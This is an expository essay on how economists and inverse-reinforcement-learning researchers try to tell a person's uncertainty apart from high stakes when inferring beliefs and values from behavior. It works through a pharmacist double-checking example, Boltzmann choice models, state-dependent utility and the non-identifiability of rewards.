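# Telling Uncertainty from High Stakes in Human Behavior

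## Why a pause or a second check is ambiguous

A pharmacist who rechecks a dose may doubt the figure, or may be nearly sure of it but think an error too grave to risk. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers face this ambiguity whenever they try to infer people's beliefs and values from their behavior. Epistemic difficulty is how hard it is for the person to find out or work out which option is better. Stakes are how much worse the wrong option would be than the right one, by the person's own values. Either can make a person slow down, hedge or look again, and the behavior alone often does not show which of them did.

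### When a check pays

Suppose that a check always finds an error if there is one. Let c be the loss to the pharmacist in time and effort from checking, p the pharmacist's own estimate of the probability that the dose is wrong, and L the loss if a wrong dose reaches the patient. The expected loss is p × L without a check and c with one, so checking is worthwhile when p × L is greater than c.

Suppose a check costs 2 (c = 2). One pharmacist is dispensing a heart drug and puts the chance of a wrong dose at 1 in 100 (p = 0.01), but an error would mean a loss of 1,000. Another is dispensing a mild skin cream from a barely legible prescription. This pharmacist has an even chance of getting the strength wrong (p = 0.5), but an error would mean a loss of only 20. The expected loss is 10 in both cases (0.01 × 1,000 and 0.5 × 20), so both pharmacists check, and both would pay up to 10 to do so. An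 observer who varied the price of a check and recorded every response still couldn't tell which pharmacist was more uncertain and which faced higher stakes.

A change that affects only one of the two factors separates them better. If the hospital adds a fine of 100 for every wrong dose, the most that the heart-drug pharmacist would pay for a check rises from 10 to 11 (0.01 × 1,100), while the skin-cream pharmacist's maximum rises from 10 to 60. Dividing each rise by the fine gives that pharmacist's p. This still assumes that a fine of 100 matters exactly as much to each pharmacist as the observer supposes.

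Epistemic difficulty also affects the rule in two opposing ways. Bad handwriting makes a check more attractive by raising p, the probability of an error, but a dose that takes three phone calls to verify makes a check less attractive by raising c, the effort of checking. A pharmacist who does not check may therefore have had an easy case or a very hard one.

Real checks miss some errors, so a check is worth only p × L times the fraction of errors it catches. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, a survey of chemotherapy nurses, cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking, a cut of about 29 percent. A check no better than that would be worth about 2.9 to either pharmacist, slightly more than its cost of 2. Both would still check, so the observer would learn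 no more about p or L.

### Other reasons to hesitate

Doubt and danger are not the only candidates. A person who hesitates may do so because:

- the options are close in value;
- the difference between them is large but hard to see;
- an error would be costly;
- the person does not yet know what they value;
- checking is cheap, habitual or done for show.

There is good evidence that closeness slows people down. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009), in *The Allocation of Time in Decision-Making*, gave 712 people 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days. The gap in value between the two sums, after discounting for delay, explained 54 percent of the variance in average decision time across the questions. The reasoning behind the prediction is simple. If people have only a rough sense of what each option is worth, and thinking sharpens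 it, then more thought is most likely to change the choice when the options are nearly equal. Where one option is clearly ahead, further thought is wasted. (The 54 percent concerns averages over many people. Single response times are much noisier.)

A person may choose slowly because the options are close in value, or out of caution because the choice matters a great deal. When the options are close, the wrong one is hardly worse than the right one, so the stakes are low. Slowness can therefore signal either high or low stakes, and an observer who treats long deliberation as a sign of importance could give the most weight to the choices the person cares about least.

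The observer can't read slowness as a sign of low stakes either, because some large differences are hard to see. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) separates comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". Two answers to a medical question may read equally well while one contains a dangerous mistake that takes an hour to find. Readers with five minutes will split about evenly between the two, just as they would if the answers were equally good.

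Experiments show that people take longer to choose both when the options are hard to evaluate and when they are close in value. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), some participants had to do sums to work out what the options in a choice about giving were worth, which slowed them down. Participants were also slowest where the statistical model predicted indifference. A long response time in such data could therefore come from the arithmetic, the near tie, or both. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) relates difficulty to the gap in value relative to how dissimilar the options are, not to the gap alone. For choices between payments at different dates, its measures of complexity strongly predicted how often people gave a different answer when they saw the same problem again.

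Response time also depends on caution, meaning how much evidence a person requires before choosing. A more cautious person takes longer over the same options, but so does a tired person or one with more text to read. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of how to learn the strength of people's preferences, lists caution, reading time, fatigue, boredom and pay among the influences on response times. An observer who wants to infer stakes from response times has to account for all of these.

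A person who does not yet know what they value is a harder case, because the checking rule assumes that L exists and that the pharmacist knows it. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points to growing evidence that people forced to choose between two options contradict themselves, hesitate, express anguish or report little confidence in their answer. The paper models some of this as latent indecision, in which the person has no settled preference and the forced answer hides this. More facts about the options might not help such a person.

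People may pay to put off a choice either because they are unsure what they prefer or because deciding takes too much effort. In the experiment behind *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), participants faced 75 decisions about lotteries and could answer "I'm not choosing now". If the final draw landed on a decision they had put off, they had to choose then and lost half a euro or half a pound. The researchers expected people to take this option if they had no favorite or if finding their favorite was too much mental work, so the response alone doesn't show which reason applied. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) found that slower choosers were also less consistent, with a correlation of 0.41 between average response time and a score for inconsistency. They may have lacked clear preferences and been prone to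 second thoughts, or they may just have been less able at the task, since the study did not measure ability.

A person may also check something twice because a rule requires it, in which case an observer learns mostly about the rule. In hospitals this may be the most common reason. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports on 298 nurses who were observed giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses, but only 36 of them, or 1 percent, got an independent check. In nearly all the rest, one nurse gave the other information that could sway the result. These required checks had no significant link with fewer errors. Where the rules left the decision to the nurses, they double-checked 26 percent of doses, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses than for the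 ones they didn't double-check. That fits the idea that nurses pay more attention when a check is voluntary, but because they chose which doses to check, differences between the doses or the nurses may account for some of the gap.

Skipped checks are also ambiguous. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, describes interviews in which nurses said that, when short of time, they chose to skip a check if the risk seemed low or if they trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy. In the pharmacist's rule, a low-risk drug means a small L, trust in one's accuracy means a small p, and time pressure raises c.

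### Inferring values from behavior

In machine learning, inferring what a person values from their behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program is given a score and learns by trial and error to raise it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that also covers the economists' version of the task, gives the example of Google Maps. Google's engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

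The score, or reward function, gives each outcome or action a number that represents how much the person values it. For the heart-drug pharmacist, it might be 0 for a correct dose, −1,000 for a wrong one and −2 for the trouble of a check. Beliefs are the probabilities a person assigns to states of the world and to the results of actions, such as the pharmacist's 1 in 100.

When someone acts on a false belief, an observer who assumes the belief is true will misread the behavior. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a diner who takes the long way to a vegetarian cafe. She may be avoiding a donut shop that would tempt her, or she may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed, in which case the cafe was not her first choice.

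Choice data can show only a person's policy, the probability that they take each action in each situation. A pharmacist's policy might be to recheck heart drugs 95% of the time and vitamins 5% of the time. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes a person as a pair of a reward function and a "planner", the paper's term for the rule, rational or not, that turns the reward function into a policy. If a pharmacist rechecks every dose, one pair that fits is a dread of errors and a planner that weighs pros and cons. Another is complete indifference to errors and a planner that repeats whatever the training course drilled in.

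A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if two reward functions lead to exactly the same expert behavior, no number of demonstrations can tell them apart. Explanations that predict exactly the same data are called observationally equivalent, as the heart-drug and skin-cream explanations are when the data consist only of checks and their prices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the fact that people can do the same thing for different reasons. Theorists have since worked out the extent of the problem when both beliefs and values are unknown.

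Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every number in the pharmacist's reward function changes no decision. But suppose the hospital introduces clearer labels, and both pharmacists now put the chance of error at 1 in 100. The heart-drug pharmacist still expects to lose 10 without a check and keeps checking. The skin-cream pharmacist expects to lose 0.2 and stops. Because they behaved identically under the old labels, the hospital could not have predicted from its records which one would stop. Rawat and Rust make the same general point that several reward functions can fit one record of behavior perfectly and still predict different behavior when the environment changes.

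### The Boltzmann formula

So far the pharmacists have followed the rule without fail. Real people are less regular, and most methods need some account of their lapses. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant. With two options, checking and skipping, and V for the value of each:

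P(check) = exp(β × V(check)) / (exp(β × V(check)) + exp(β × V(skip)))

The constant β is the rationality parameter. When it is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is large, the person almost always chooses the better option. For the heart-drug pharmacist, checking is worth −2 and skipping is worth −10, a difference of 8. The formula predicts that the pharmacist checks half the time if β is 0, 88 percent of the time if β is 0.25, and all but about 3 times in 10,000 if β is 1.

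The formula does not specify the psychological source of the randomness, which may be error. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person makes no mistake and acts on something the observer cannot see. For example, the pharmacist may have skipped the check because the doctor had phoned that morning to confirm the dose. Critics also doubt that one constant can describe human error.

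Even if the formula is exactly right, the ambiguity remains, because the probability depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value. A rate of 88 percent fits a difference of 8 with β at 0.25 and a difference of 1 with β at 2 equally well. A person who picks the better option 52 percent of the time may be choosing between near equals (a difference of 0.08 with β at 1), or may barely be able to tell which option is better when the stakes are high (a difference of 8 with β at 0.01).

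Anyone who builds a system to learn values from behavior has to choose between such readings, knowingly or not, and a wrong choice gives the system a wrong goal. A program that mistook the skin-cream pharmacist's doubt for concern about serious harm would guard against a wrong cream as if it were a disaster. The opposite mistake is to take ignorance for indifference. If people split evenly between a sound medical answer and one with a mistake they didn't notice, a program trained on their votes would learn that the mistake does not matter.

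## Theory: choices when beliefs and values are both unknown

Suppose both pharmacists are perfectly rational. They hold consistent probabilities, know what they value, and always take the option with the smaller expected loss. An observer who knows all this still can't recover their beliefs and values from their choices alone. Economists found this problem in single choices, where a change in probabilities can offset a change in values. Sequences of choices raise a further problem, which remains even if the observer knows the person's beliefs exactly.

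### Trading probability against utility

The standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In his framework, a person does not know which of several states of the world is the true one, and each option has a consequence in each state. The pharmacist faces two states, "dose right" and "dose wrong". The value of an option is a sum over the states:

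value = P(right) × U(option, right) + P(wrong) × U(option, wrong)

U stands for utility, the economists' counterpart of a reward function. Each probability enters the sum only as a multiplier of a utility, so doubling the probability of a state and halving every utility in that state leaves their products unchanged. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2025) gives the general result that any set of probabilities that rules out no state can be combined with some set of utilities to predict exactly the choices the person makes, however many choices the observer records.

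Here are two accounts of the heart-drug pharmacist:

| Account | State | Probability | Loss from skipping | Loss from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, high stakes | Dose right | 0.99 | 0 | 2 |
| Confident, high stakes | Dose wrong | 0.01 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Doubtful, low stakes | Dose right | 0.5 | 0 | 3.96 |
| Doubtful, low stakes | Dose wrong | 0.5 | 20 | 0.04 |

On both accounts, skipping the check has an expected loss of 10 and checking has an expected loss of 2. The person in the doubtful account resembles the skin-cream pharmacist, except that the pharmacist minds checking equally whether the dose is right or wrong, while this person minds it 99 times as much when the dose is right. With that adjustment, the two accounts match on every option an observer could offer, including side bets on whether the dose is wrong.

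Economists call utility state-dependent when the worth of the same thing varies with the state. Examples are easy to find, though the idea may seem contrived when applied to a pharmacist's effort. Tsakas adapts one from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. A man is paralyzed by an illness and may recover within the year. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must put his chance of recovery at 90 percent. But she may have more use for money if he recovers. If it is worth three times as much to her then, the same indifference implies that she puts his chance at 75 percent.

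*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) gives a more extreme example. A political expert believes that a candidate will win, and considers this so disastrous that no payment would matter to her afterwards. She will therefore bet nothing on the outcome she expects, and anyone who reads her bets as forecasts will wrongly conclude that she expects the candidate to lose.

Paying people for accurate forecasts does not avoid the problem, because a payment for accuracy is itself a bet. Under the most popular scheme, the payment shrinks as the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome grows. Tsakas calculates that if the wife thinks recovery and paralysis equally likely, and money is worth three times as much to her if he recovers, she does best to report a 75 percent chance of recovery.

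Savage told Aumann that the problem was serious, but "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". Most researchers have also accepted it, and assume that money is worth the same in every state. Tsakas points out that this assumption is harmless if the aim is only to predict more choices of the same kind, since all the accounts that match the observed choices give the same predictions about the wife's insurance. They give different predictions about whether she will book a vacation for next summer. The economist Drèze gives another reason to separate beliefs from values, which is that people often think a medical decision should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities.

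One way to separate beliefs from values is to ask about imaginary situations. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, derived probabilities and utilities together by requiring a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those they would have under a hypothetical set of probabilities. An observer could ask both pharmacists to imagine an even chance of a wrong dose. The heart-drug pharmacist would then pay up to 500 for a check, and the skin-cream pharmacist would still pay 10. The observer can calculate the size of each loss from these answers, then use it with the price each pharmacist would actually pay to work out p.

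The method has two weaknesses. First, its results can depend on which imaginary probabilities the observer picks. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* shows that the 1983 system does not guarantee a unique answer, though another system, first designed by Karni and Schmeidler, does. Second, nobody acts on an imaginary choice, so the evidence is what people say they would do. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond actual choices in this way.

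### Why a policy leaves the reward open

Many decisions have delayed consequences that lead to further decisions. Researchers model these decisions with a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, a reward and the probability of each next state. A discount factor, γ, reduces the weight of later rewards. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the person expects to follow.

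We can learn only the differences between action values from data on a person's policy, even if the data are unlimited. In the Boltzmann model with β set to 1, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals the difference between the two action values. A pharmacist who checks 88 percent of the time chooses checking about 7.3 times as often as skipping, and the logarithm of 7.3 is about 2, so checking is worth about 2 more than skipping. Values of −2 for checking and −4 for skipping would produce the same behavior as values of 100 and 98.

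These differences leave many reward functions open, and there is a recipe for producing them. Assign any number Φ(s), a "potential", to each state s. Then change the reward as follows:

new reward(s, a) = old reward(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × expected Φ(next state)

The first step of any plan now earns an extra Φ(first state) − γ × Φ(second state), on average. The second step, after discounting, earns an extra γ × Φ(second state) − γ² × Φ(third state). The second term of each step cancels the first term of the next, so only Φ(first state) is left over the whole plan. The person can't choose their starting state, so every plan gains the same amount and the best plan remains the best. Machine-learning researchers call this potential-based reward shaping.

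The same holds for people who choose with some randomness. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that shaping raises the value of every action in a state by Φ(s), which cancels out of the Boltzmann formula. Conversely, if two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann policy under the same transition probabilities and discount factor, some potential turns one into the other. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021).

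In the pharmacist's case, shaping can turn a fear of harm into a dislike of skipping checks. Suppose that skipping has a reward of 0 at the time but leads to an injured patient with probability 0.01, and that the injury then has a reward of −1,000. Checking has a reward of −2 and prevents the injury. If the state "patient injured" has a potential of 1,000 and every other state has a potential of 0, and we ignore discounting over so short a time, the reward for the injury becomes 0 (−1,000 + 1,000). The reward for skipping becomes −10 (0 − 0.01 × 1,000), and the reward for checking stays at −2. The new reward function describes someone who does not care whether patients come to harm but hates skipping checks, and who checks exactly as often as the person who fears the harm.

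The two pharmacists would behave differently if the hospital introduced labels that cut the chance of a wrong dose to 1 in 1,000. The one who fears harm would then expect to lose only 1 by skipping the check and would stop checking, while the one who hates skipping would continue.

If the person's beliefs are also unknown, the gap between data and unknowns is much wider. For |S| states and |A| actions, Rawat and Rust count 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns: one discount factor, the rewards, and the person's beliefs about where each action leads. The policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) numbers. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 211 unknowns (1 + 10 + 200), nearly all of them beliefs, and only 10 observed quantities. (Rawat and Rust describe this as "more equations than unknowns", but their count shows the reverse.) The figure of 211 is approximate because it treats one reward in each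 state as known and ignores the fact that probabilities must add up to 1. Correcting for both gives 201, which is still far more than 10.

Some questions can be answered even when the reward cannot be identified. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the logarithm of the person's own policy as a stand-in for the reward. For the pharmacist who checks 88 percent of the time, this stand-in is −0.13 for checking and −2.12 for skipping. These numbers contain no information about patients, but they correctly measure how much worse off the pharmacist would be, by the pharmacist's own values, if they never checked, because shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy. The comparison holds only if the chances of error stay the same.

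### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

The most common way to reduce the number of unknowns is to assume that people's beliefs are correct, which economists call rational expectations. The observer estimates the transition probabilities from records of what happened and treats them as the person's own beliefs. In the example with 10 states, this removes the 200 unknown beliefs. The assumption also rules out every case in which someone acts on a mistaken belief, such as the diner who sets out for a noodle shop that has closed. An observer who knows that 1 dose in 100 is wrong, and assumes that the skin-cream pharmacist knows it too, would estimate that pharmacist's loss from an error at 1,000 instead of 20.

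Even if a person's beliefs are correct, the observer can still shape the reward without changing the predicted choices. To remove this freedom, many economists assume that the observer knows the reward of one action in each state. In Rust's well-known study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine, which has a known price. Kang explains how to work out the other rewards. If a person rarely takes the known action in some state, the alternatives there must be much better, so the state must be worth more. Applying this to every state gives a set of equations with a single solution for the states' values. The choice frequencies then give the value of every other action, and subtracting the future value the person expects after an action leaves its immediate reward.

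Kang describes this assumption as "a normalization, not a restriction", because for any policy, some reward function that satisfies the assumption will fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can produce wrong predictions even when the model fits perfectly. Both are right, but Rawat and Rust's point is the one that matters for learning what a person values. Suppose an observer correctly sets the reward for skipping at 0 but wrongly sets the reward in the state "patient injured" at 0 too. Checking must then be worth +8 to explain the pharmacist's behavior. The observer would conclude that the pharmacist enjoys checking and expect the checks to continue after the new labels arrived.

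Another option is to assume that rewards depend only on the state, not on the action. This rules out the explanation that the pharmacist hates to skip checks, since skipping is an action. Whether it removes the remaining ambiguity depends on how actions move the person between states. As Kang explains, shaping subtracts a term that depends on where each action leads, so the shaped reward stays independent of the action only if that term is the same for every action. If the actions lead to sufficiently varied states, only a potential that is the same in every state meets this condition, and it adds only a harmless constant to the reward. Kim and colleagues (2021) worked out which decision processes meet such conditions when the outcome of each action is certain. These results hold only if the assumption about rewards is true, and for checks it often isn't. When a nurse checks because the rules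 require it, the reward depends on the action, whatever happens to the patient.

An observer can also treat the rewards as known and infer the beliefs. This suits games such as tennis, where it is reasonable to suppose that the server wants to win. But knowing the rewards does not fully identify the beliefs. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyzes experiments in which people chose between two cages, A and B, and earned a known reward for the right choice. A person who thinks A is 51 percent likely to be right chooses it, and so does a person who thinks it is 99 percent likely. Without randomness in the choices, a range of beliefs fits the data equally well.

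### Watching the same person under different probabilities

Changing the chance of an error while the person's values stay fixed can take the place of these assumptions. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved that behavior in two environments determines the reward function, up to a constant, if the transition probabilities differ enough between the two.

The hospital's new labels supply such a pair. Let H be the loss from an injured patient, and let D be the sum of everything else that favors checking over skipping, such as a dislike of skipping minus the effort of a check. With error probability p, checking is worth p × H + D more than skipping. Suppose that β is known to be 0.25 and that the pharmacist checks 88 percent of doses with the old labels and 44 percent with the new ones. The Boltzmann formula converts these rates into differences in value of 8 and −1:

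0.01 × H + D = 8

0.001 × H + D = −1

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.009 × H = 9, so H is 1,000 and D is −2. This pharmacist fears harm and finds checks a nuisance. If the rate had stayed at 88 percent, H would have been 0 and D would have been 8, and this would have been the pharmacist who hates to skip.

The calculation assumes that the pharmacist knows how well the labels work. A pharmacist who thinks the labels have only halved the risk, to 0.005, will still value checking at 3 more than skipping. The observer, who uses the true figure of 0.001, will then put H at about 556 and mistake the pharmacist's outdated belief for weaker concern for patients.

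Drèze took a similar approach to state-dependent utility, starting with his doctoral thesis in 1958. Probabilities can change because the person acts to influence events, or because new information arrives. His example is a sailor who plans to cross the Atlantic as a storm builds. The sailor may meet no storm, one that does minor damage, or one that brings down the mast. Taking on a crew changes the odds between minor damage and losing the mast. Waiting for tomorrow's forecast changes the odds of meeting the storm at all. Neither change is enough on its own, but together they let an observer separate the sailor's probabilities from his utilities. In general, the observer needs as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states, and Drèze concedes that most situations don't provide that many. He also assumes that the forecast has known probabilities and that taking on a crew does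 not change how much the sailor minds each outcome.

Tsakas uses new information in a way that works for a single event. Suppose the paralyzed man joins a drug trial, and his wife knows he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. The observer offers her one set of bets on which he got, settled only if he recovers, and another set settled only if he doesn't. Each bet pays out within a single state of health, so it no longer matters that money is worth more to her in one state than in the other. Suppose her bets show that she puts the chance he got the drug at 80 percent if he recovers and 40 percent if he stays paralyzed. The overall chance of the drug is 50 percent, so she must put his chance of recovery in the trial at 25 percent, since 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50. Her chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.20, or 5 percent. He has a 50 percent chance of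 getting the placebo, so she must put his chance of recovery without the drug at 0.05 / 0.50, or 10 percent.

This method needs only ordinary bets, but it rests on assumptions that no bet can test. The wife must not care which treatment her husband got once she knows whether he recovered, must accept the 50 percent figure, and must believe that a placebo leaves his chances unchanged. Tsakas argues that these assumptions are easier to defend than assuming that she values money equally whether or not he recovers.

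An observer who knows the probabilities in each case can learn from many separate decisions instead of from a change in the environment. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study a person who must repeatedly choose between two actions without being sure which is correct, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The best rule is to treat when the probability of a heart attack is above some threshold, which depends on how bad a needless treatment is relative to a missed heart attack. An observer who knows each patient's probability and sees the level at which the doctor starts treating can work out how the doctor weighs the two mistakes.

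The pharmacists have such thresholds too. If each check counts as a loss of 2, the heart-drug pharmacist should check whenever the chance of an error is above 0.002 (2 ÷ 1,000), and the skin-cream pharmacist whenever it is above 0.1 (2 ÷ 20). The observer can tell them apart by prescriptions with error chances between 0.002 and 0.1, which the heart-drug pharmacist checks and the skin-cream pharmacist doesn't. If every prescription were plainly right or plainly wrong, the two would behave identically and the observer would learn almost nothing about their stakes.

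Uncertainty therefore helps the observer. Laidlaw and Russell present this as a surprise because earlier researchers had expected uncertainty to make preferences harder to learn. The number of decisions an observer needs is inversely proportional to both how common cases near the threshold are and the error the observer will accept, so halving the error takes about twice as many decisions. Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to some people who decide imperfectly, for example because they ignore part of the evidence, but the problem is harder when a person's rationality is entirely unknown.

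The uncertainty helps only because the observer knows its size and the person judges it correctly. An overconfident pharmacist who thinks errors are one-fifth as likely as they are would start checking at a true probability of 0.01 instead of 0.002. The observer would estimate the loss from an error at 200 when it is really 1,000. If the observer doesn't know how hard each case is for the person, a high threshold can result from either confidence or low stakes, as before.

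### Adding a known penalty

The hospital's fine of 100 for every wrong dose raises the stakes by a known amount without changing the probability. The most a pharmacist would pay for a check rises from p × L to p × (L + 100), a difference of 100 × p, which doesn't depend on the unknown L. One pharmacist's maximum rises from 10 to 11 and the other's from 10 to 60, so dividing each rise by 100 gives that pharmacist's p. Dividing the original 10 by p then gives the losses, 1,000 for the heart drug and 20 for the skin cream.

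This works only if the fine adds to the existing loss, L, without changing it. A pharmacist may already fear an error partly because it could lead to dismissal. If the hospital fines people instead of dismissing them, the fine replaces part of L, and the observer will underestimate p.

The value of money must also be linear, so that a fine of 100 hurts 100 times as much as paying 1 for a check. If a fine of 100 feels like a loss of 150, the heart-drug pharmacist's maximum rises by 1.5, and the observer will estimate p as 0.015. A smaller fine would reduce this error but also produce a smaller change in price, which is harder to measure.

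Money must also be worth the same whether the dose is right or wrong. Otherwise, the two accounts in the table again can't be told apart. On the doubtful account, p is 0.5, but anything that happens when the dose is wrong counts for only a fiftieth as much as on the confident account. The fine of 100 therefore feels like 2, and the expected loss rises from 10 to 11 (0.5 × 22), exactly as it does on the confident account. An observer can use responses to the fine to tell the heart-drug pharmacist from the skin-cream pharmacist, but not from someone who is full of doubt and would hardly notice a fine after harming a patient. Tsakas notes that the assumption is weaker than it may seem. The pharmacist may feel far worse when the dose is wrong, as long as each extra unit of money matters as much as it does when the dose is right.

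Finally, the fine must not make the pharmacist more careful. Economists call it moral hazard when people can influence the events that determine their payoffs, and *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) analyzes how people bet in such cases. Suppose the skin-cream pharmacist responds to the fine by reading each prescription more slowly, which lowers the chance of a wrong dose from 0.5 to 0.3. The pharmacist would now pay at most 36 (0.3 × 120) for a check, instead of 60. That is 26 more than before the fine, which suggests a p of 0.26, lower than the chance of an error either before or after the fine.

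## Theory: choices when the person's rationality is unknown

A pharmacist's response to a fine or a new label reveals what the pharmacist values only if the response is sensible. People often exaggerate dangers or act from habit instead. An observer who doesn't know how rational a person is has to infer both what the person wants and how well they pursue it from the same record of behavior. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that, without further assumptions, this record is consistent with any preferences.

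### Any values can fit any behavior

The proof assumes that the observer knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. Any reward function, however absurd, can be combined with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the person's policy. This combination fits the behavior perfectly, so the observer can't rule out any reward function.

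Suppose the chance of a wrong heart-drug dose is 1 in 100 and the pharmacist always checks. All of these accounts fit:

| Account | Reward for a wrong dose | Reward for a check | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | −1,000 | −2 | Picks the better option |
| Anxious | −100 | −2 | Treats errors as ten times as likely as they are, then picks the option that seems better |
| Perverse | +1,000 | +2 | Picks the worse option |
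| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows the training course, whatever the rewards |

The careful pharmacist would lose 10 on average by skipping a check, and so checks. The anxious pharmacist would lose only 1 on average by skipping (0.01 × 100) but acts as if the expected loss were 10, and so checks against their own interest. The perverse pharmacist would gain 10 on average by skipping and only 2 by checking, but checks because it is the worse option.

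Observing the pharmacists in more environments doesn't help tell them apart. When the new labels cut the chance of an error to 1 in 1,000, the careful pharmacist stops checking, as before. The anxious pharmacist acts as if the expected loss from skipping were 1 and stops too. The perverse pharmacist would now gain 1 by skipping and 2 by checking, and also stops because skipping is now the worse option. The indifferent pharmacist stops as well if the course taught people to check only when the risk is above 1 in 500.

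The hospital's fine of 100 is more useful, but it still requires an assumption about the planner. With the fine, the most the anxious pharmacist would pay for a check rises from 10 to 20 (0.1 × 200), while the careful pharmacist would pay at most 11. However, a careful pharmacist who feels every fine as ten times its size would also pay up to 20. No fine can identify the perverse pharmacist, who is assumed to enjoy fines and avoid them by mistake.

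*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the proof, points out that two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behavior but lead a program that acts on them to do very different things. In physics, by contrast, it rarely matters which of two theories with identical predictions is used. A program would make checks easier for the careful pharmacist, talk the anxious one out of them, and let wrong doses through for the perverse one. A reader of the post comments that a program might reasonably conclude that someone who drinks coffee every morning would prefer not to need it, but that similar reasoning might lead it to conclude that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake.

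Hedging doesn't guarantee low regret, either. Regret is how much worse a course of action is than the best one available, by the person's own reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that whatever the program does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward function that fits the behavior. In the pharmacist example, a wrong choice between checking and skipping has a regret of 8 under both the careful and the perverse accounts. A program that flips a coin has an average regret of 4 under either account, and any other rule has an average regret of more than 4 under one of them.

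### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The perverse pharmacist seems more contrived than the careful one. Mindermann and Armstrong tested this intuition with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

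They describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy:

- a planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

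A few extra lines turn the shortest program for the policy into any of these pairs. No pair that fits can be much shorter than that program, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. Reversing a realistic pair, as in the perverse account, also takes little extra code, since it only adds two minus signs.

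To show that Occam's razor would choose a degenerate pair, Mindermann and Armstrong also need the realistic pair to be clearly longer. They think it is, mainly because it must include details of people's mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such details, because they imply that the person is always right or always wrong.

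This part of the argument is weaker. A realistic account of a person is complicated, but so is the person's behavior, and every degenerate pair contains a full description of that behavior. If people have goals and a biased way of pursuing them, the shortest program for their behavior might work by applying the biased planner to the goals. The realistic pair would then be about as short as any other. Mindermann and Armstrong reply that people have looked for a simple way to get from behavior to goals for thousands of years without finding one. They accept that this isn't proof and call their claim a conjecture. The problem of reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the realistic pair is the simplest, its reversal is nearly as simple.

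Reviewers of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper for a 2018 conference also had doubts. One complained that it made strong claims about human behavior without any data from people. Another thought the impossibility theorem added little to the one by Everitt and colleagues, and said the paper hadn't justified its assumption that the realistic pair is complex even for someone who already knows the policy, though Mindermann and Armstrong's reply persuaded the reviewer on this last point. The reviewer also objected that "nearly as simple" may not mean much, because the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length. If the extra code runs to 100 bits, a vast number of other pairs could be just as simple.

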